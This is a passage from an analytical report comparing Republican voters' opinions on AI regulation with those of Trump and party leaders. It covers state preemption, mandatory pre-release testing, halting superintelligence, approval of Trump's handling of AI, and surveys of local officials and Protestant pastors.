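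The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium is a worse guide to Republican senators' views, because many of them had been willing to pass it until negotiations over a compromise collapsed. By the final vote, they had little to gain from defending it.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, the largest group of Republican voters (47%) wanted states to be able to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. That is close to Blackburn's position, and it is also compatible with Trump's stated goal of a single national framework, provided that Congress passes the framework before blocking state laws.

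Voters and Trump therefore disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress acts. His December 2025 order told officials to challenge state laws before Congress had replaced them. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called a consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year". The longer Congress takes, the more the interim rules matter, and a plurality of Republicans sides with Blackburn and the governors on those rules.

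### Testing before release

The ARI poll gives the most detailed comparison of Republican voters with their leaders on testing, because several of its questions describe or quote officials' statements. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for the poll on 8–10 May 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. The sample left out independents who lean Republican, so it represents committed members of the party. Of the respondents, 36% were 65 or older.

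In one question, respondents chose among three approaches to overseeing advanced AI, with no "not sure" option. Seventy-one per cent chose independent security testing required by law for the most advanced systems, 17% chose voluntary testing by companies of their own systems, and 12% chose no testing standards of either kind. The table shows this question and others from the same poll.

| Question | Stricter or pro-oversight answer | Lighter or opposed answer | Other |
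|---|---|---|---|
| How to oversee advanced AI | 71% testing required by law | 17% voluntary | 12% no standards |
| Whose view is closer to yours | 71% Bessent | 12% Sacks | 17% not sure |
| Trump's plan to let the government test systems before release | 77% support | 13% oppose | 11% not sure |
| Safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents, as Trump suggested | 89% agree | 5% disagree | 6% not sure |
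| Required audits by independent third parties | 85% support | 7% oppose | 8% not sure |
| Big Tech should not police itself | 82% agree | 11% disagree | 7% not sure |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.)

Some of ARI's wording favours the strict answer. Few people would admit to wanting Big Tech to "police" itself. Another question asked how the government should approach "risky" AI systems. Half of Republican voters chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and only 9% chose "neither". The two strict answers total 91%, but this overstates support for mandatory review, because 29% of the same people had just declined to choose testing required by law. At least 20% of respondents must have switched to a strict answer when there was no voluntary one. The 71% who chose testing required by law is a better measure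 of support because that question included a voluntary option.

The comparison of Bessent and Sacks is less informative than it looks. Neither quotation mentions testing. Almost anyone could endorse a promise to "make sure that things stay safe", and some of the poll's older respondents may have disliked the slang in "let the private sector cook". One advantage of the question is that a loyal Republican could choose either man without siding against the president, since both had served Trump and the poll named them and their jobs. Nearly six times as many picked the official who talked about safety as picked the other.

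At least 48% of these voters favoured both mandatory testing and Trump's plan (71 + 77 − 100). The two positions were compatible, because the question about Trump's plan said only that it would "allow" the government to test systems, not whether a company could refuse. A month later, the administration made its framework voluntary, so companies could refuse.

A real gap opened here between Trump and Republican voters, although the 71% figure overstates its size. In the poll's voluntary option, companies tested their own systems, whereas under the June framework they give the government access to those systems. Some people who don't trust companies to test themselves might accept government testing, even if companies could in theory decline it. The AI Policy Institute's June question came closer to the actual dispute, and Republicans preferred required government review over voluntary government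 review by 62% to 24%.

The policy has also been less voluntary in practice than on paper. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as effectively a licensing system. That might satisfy Republicans who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but it would not satisfy those who want a published standard that applies equally to every company.

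Trump's agreement of 29 September narrowed the gap further in substance, because it included independent auditors, and 85% of ARI's respondents had supported third-party audits. But those respondents supported requiring audits, while Trump's agreement leaves companies a choice. Hawley's proposal for mandatory federal evaluation is closer to what most Republican voters say they want, and Bessent's remark is compatible with that proposal. Voters agree with all three men that someone other than the company should check the most powerful systems.

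The *Trump and AI* poll began the day after Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. That is some evidence that his September posts attacking safety rules had no large immediate effect on Republicans' views. However, the poll has no earlier reading to compare with, many respondents would not yet have seen the posts, and Republicans who believe that Trump himself keeps AI safe could choose "safety" and still agree with him.

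### Stopping superintelligence

When offered several positions, most Republican voters choose one that neither Trump nor the advocates of a halt hold. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 69% of Republicans preferred mandatory guardrails to a temporary ban on more powerful AI, and 77% preferred them to no regulation. Most agree with Trump that development should not stop, but disagree with him that a president is the only guardrail AI needs.

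Bannon's position is closer to theirs than the word "prohibition" suggests. The ban he endorsed would end once scientists and the public supported ending it. Moore and Rodriguez also objected to machines that nobody can control. In the June poll, 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control. Most Republican voters therefore accept the reason for a halt, but the polls show much less support for a law enforcing one if it would delay products or let China move ahead.

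Many of these voters probably have a doubt about China similar to Vance's. Politico found MAGA voters evenly split on making AI safer if that might mean China develops it faster. Large numbers of Republicans could agree with a politician who says that superintelligence is dangerous but that America cannot stop alone, though this position leaves the policy question open.

The gap between Trump and his party on the speed of AI development is small enough to be uncertain. Labow reported that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. That figure comes from 669 Republicans and has a margin of error of 4.7 points (AP-NORC, 2026), so the true share could be slightly under half. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico quoted by the Associated Press, worried that AI would be overused and make people lazy, but said that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

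Trump has also made future polls harder to interpret. On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI in general "superintelligence", Scanlon reports. If the usage spreads, a Republican who is asked about banning superintelligence might think of chatbots, or of one of the president's projects. Pollsters will need to define the term in the question, as Bryson Gillette did, and even then some respondents may react to the word before they reach the definition.

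### Approval of Trump on AI

If Republicans minded the differences between their views and Trump's, they might rate him lower on AI. Polls of the whole public show low approval of his handling of AI, though the figures look inconsistent at first.

| Poll, 2026 | Approve, or "well" | Disapprove, or "poorly" | Approval among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September | 19% | 52% | 27% |
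| UMass Poll, September | 23% | 57% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | 31% | 67% | 32% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | 26% | 56% | 32% |

(Fortune gives the AP-NORC disapproval figure, and EconoTimes the Reuters/Ipsos result.)

Most of the variation comes from how many people gave no view. Among people who took a side, approval ranged only from 27% to 32%. There is no sign that the September agreement with technology companies improved Trump's standing, since the November result is about the same as AP-NORC's from just before it.

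Labow gives no separate approval figure for Republicans, but the total allows an estimate. Suppose that Republicans were 39% of adults, as in AP-NORC's May sample, Democrats 41% and everyone else 20%. In *Trump and AI*, 4% of Democrats and 23% of independents with a view approved of his handling of AI. If the same was true in the AP-NORC poll, Republican approval would have been

(31 − 0.41 × 4 − 0.20 × 23) / 0.39 ≈ 63%.

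In the *Trump and AI* poll itself, the 40% approval among Republicans becomes 69% once the unsure are left out. So roughly two-thirds of Republicans with an opinion approve of how Trump handles AI, and many have no opinion. (The two polls define independents differently, which makes the 63% approximate.)

In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, the same share who approved of his performance as president, so AI does not appear to be a special weakness for him. He did worse on the economy (26%) and better on immigration (39%). Many people probably answer a question about Trump and AI mainly according to their opinion of Trump. That would explain why most Republicans with an opinion approve of his handling of AI even though most also want rules he opposes. Approval of Trump on AI is therefore poor evidence that his voters share his policy, and disapproval among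 Democrats is equally poor evidence of their views on AI policy.

Republicans are less loyal when asked about the party. The Associated Press reports that only about half said the Republican Party was better equipped than the Democrats to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party. The figures were similar among Democrats. A Republican senator who breaks with the party's position on AI therefore has little established trust to overcome.

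### Local officials and state legislators

Famous politicians are a small and unusual group, so surveys of less prominent leaders are a useful check. The best one that reports results by party is several years old. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, with just over 500 in each wave.

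| Share of officials who thought AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| All | 56% | 74% |

Republican support rose by 25 points in a year, and the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. If about 200 Republicans answered each wave, the margin of error on their change was 9 to 10 points, so the rise was real. It happened while a Democrat was president and before most national Republicans had taken a position on AI, so party cues are an unlikely cause. Officials of both parties also held similar views about most of AI's effects and differed more over what government should do about them, a pattern similar to that among voters in 2026.

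The 68% is close to the 61% of Republican voters who wanted more or stricter regulation in two October 2026 polls. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and Trump had been promoting AI for nearly two years by the time the voters were polled. Some of the Republican officials could have changed their minds again. They also had little at stake, since 57% of officials of all parties thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make such decisions.

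Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's more recent survey covered officials with more power over AI but included only 129 state legislators. If half were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be about 12 points. The survey can't show whether Republican legislators are closer to Trump or to their voters. Repeating Hatz and colleagues' survey would be more useful, particularly if the officials' constituents were also asked the same questions.

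### Pastors

Religious leaders differ more clearly from their followers. Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift* includes a December 2025 online survey of 442 Protestant pastors, conducted a month after its survey of the public.

| View | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 72% | 57% |
| AI is biased | 79% | 54% |
| AI is making the world a better place | 55% | 62% |
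| AI is improving my life | 59% | 66% |

The public sample included about 360 practising Christians, so the margin of error on each gap is roughly 7 points. Pastors are clearly more likely to call AI a threat, and much more likely to call it biased. They may be slightly less positive about its benefits, but those gaps are about as large as chance could produce.

Age is unlikely to explain the pastors' worry, because pastors tend to be older than the general public, and older people in Barna's data were the least likely to see AI as high risk. Pastors' work is a better explanation, since someone who teaches scripture for a living has reason to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong, and may also see AI as competition. Daniel Copeland, who runs research at Barna Group, suggests pastors' caution could be a "necessary counterbalance" as Christians adopt the technology.

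The survey is limited evidence about the religious right. The pastors came from all kinds of Protestant churches, including liberal ones, and the practising Christians included Catholics. Neither group said what government should do. Still, the results suggest that evangelical leaders may not speak for their congregations. When Moore and Rodriguez warn Trump about uncontrollable machines, they may well be expressing a worry more common among pastors than among churchgoers.
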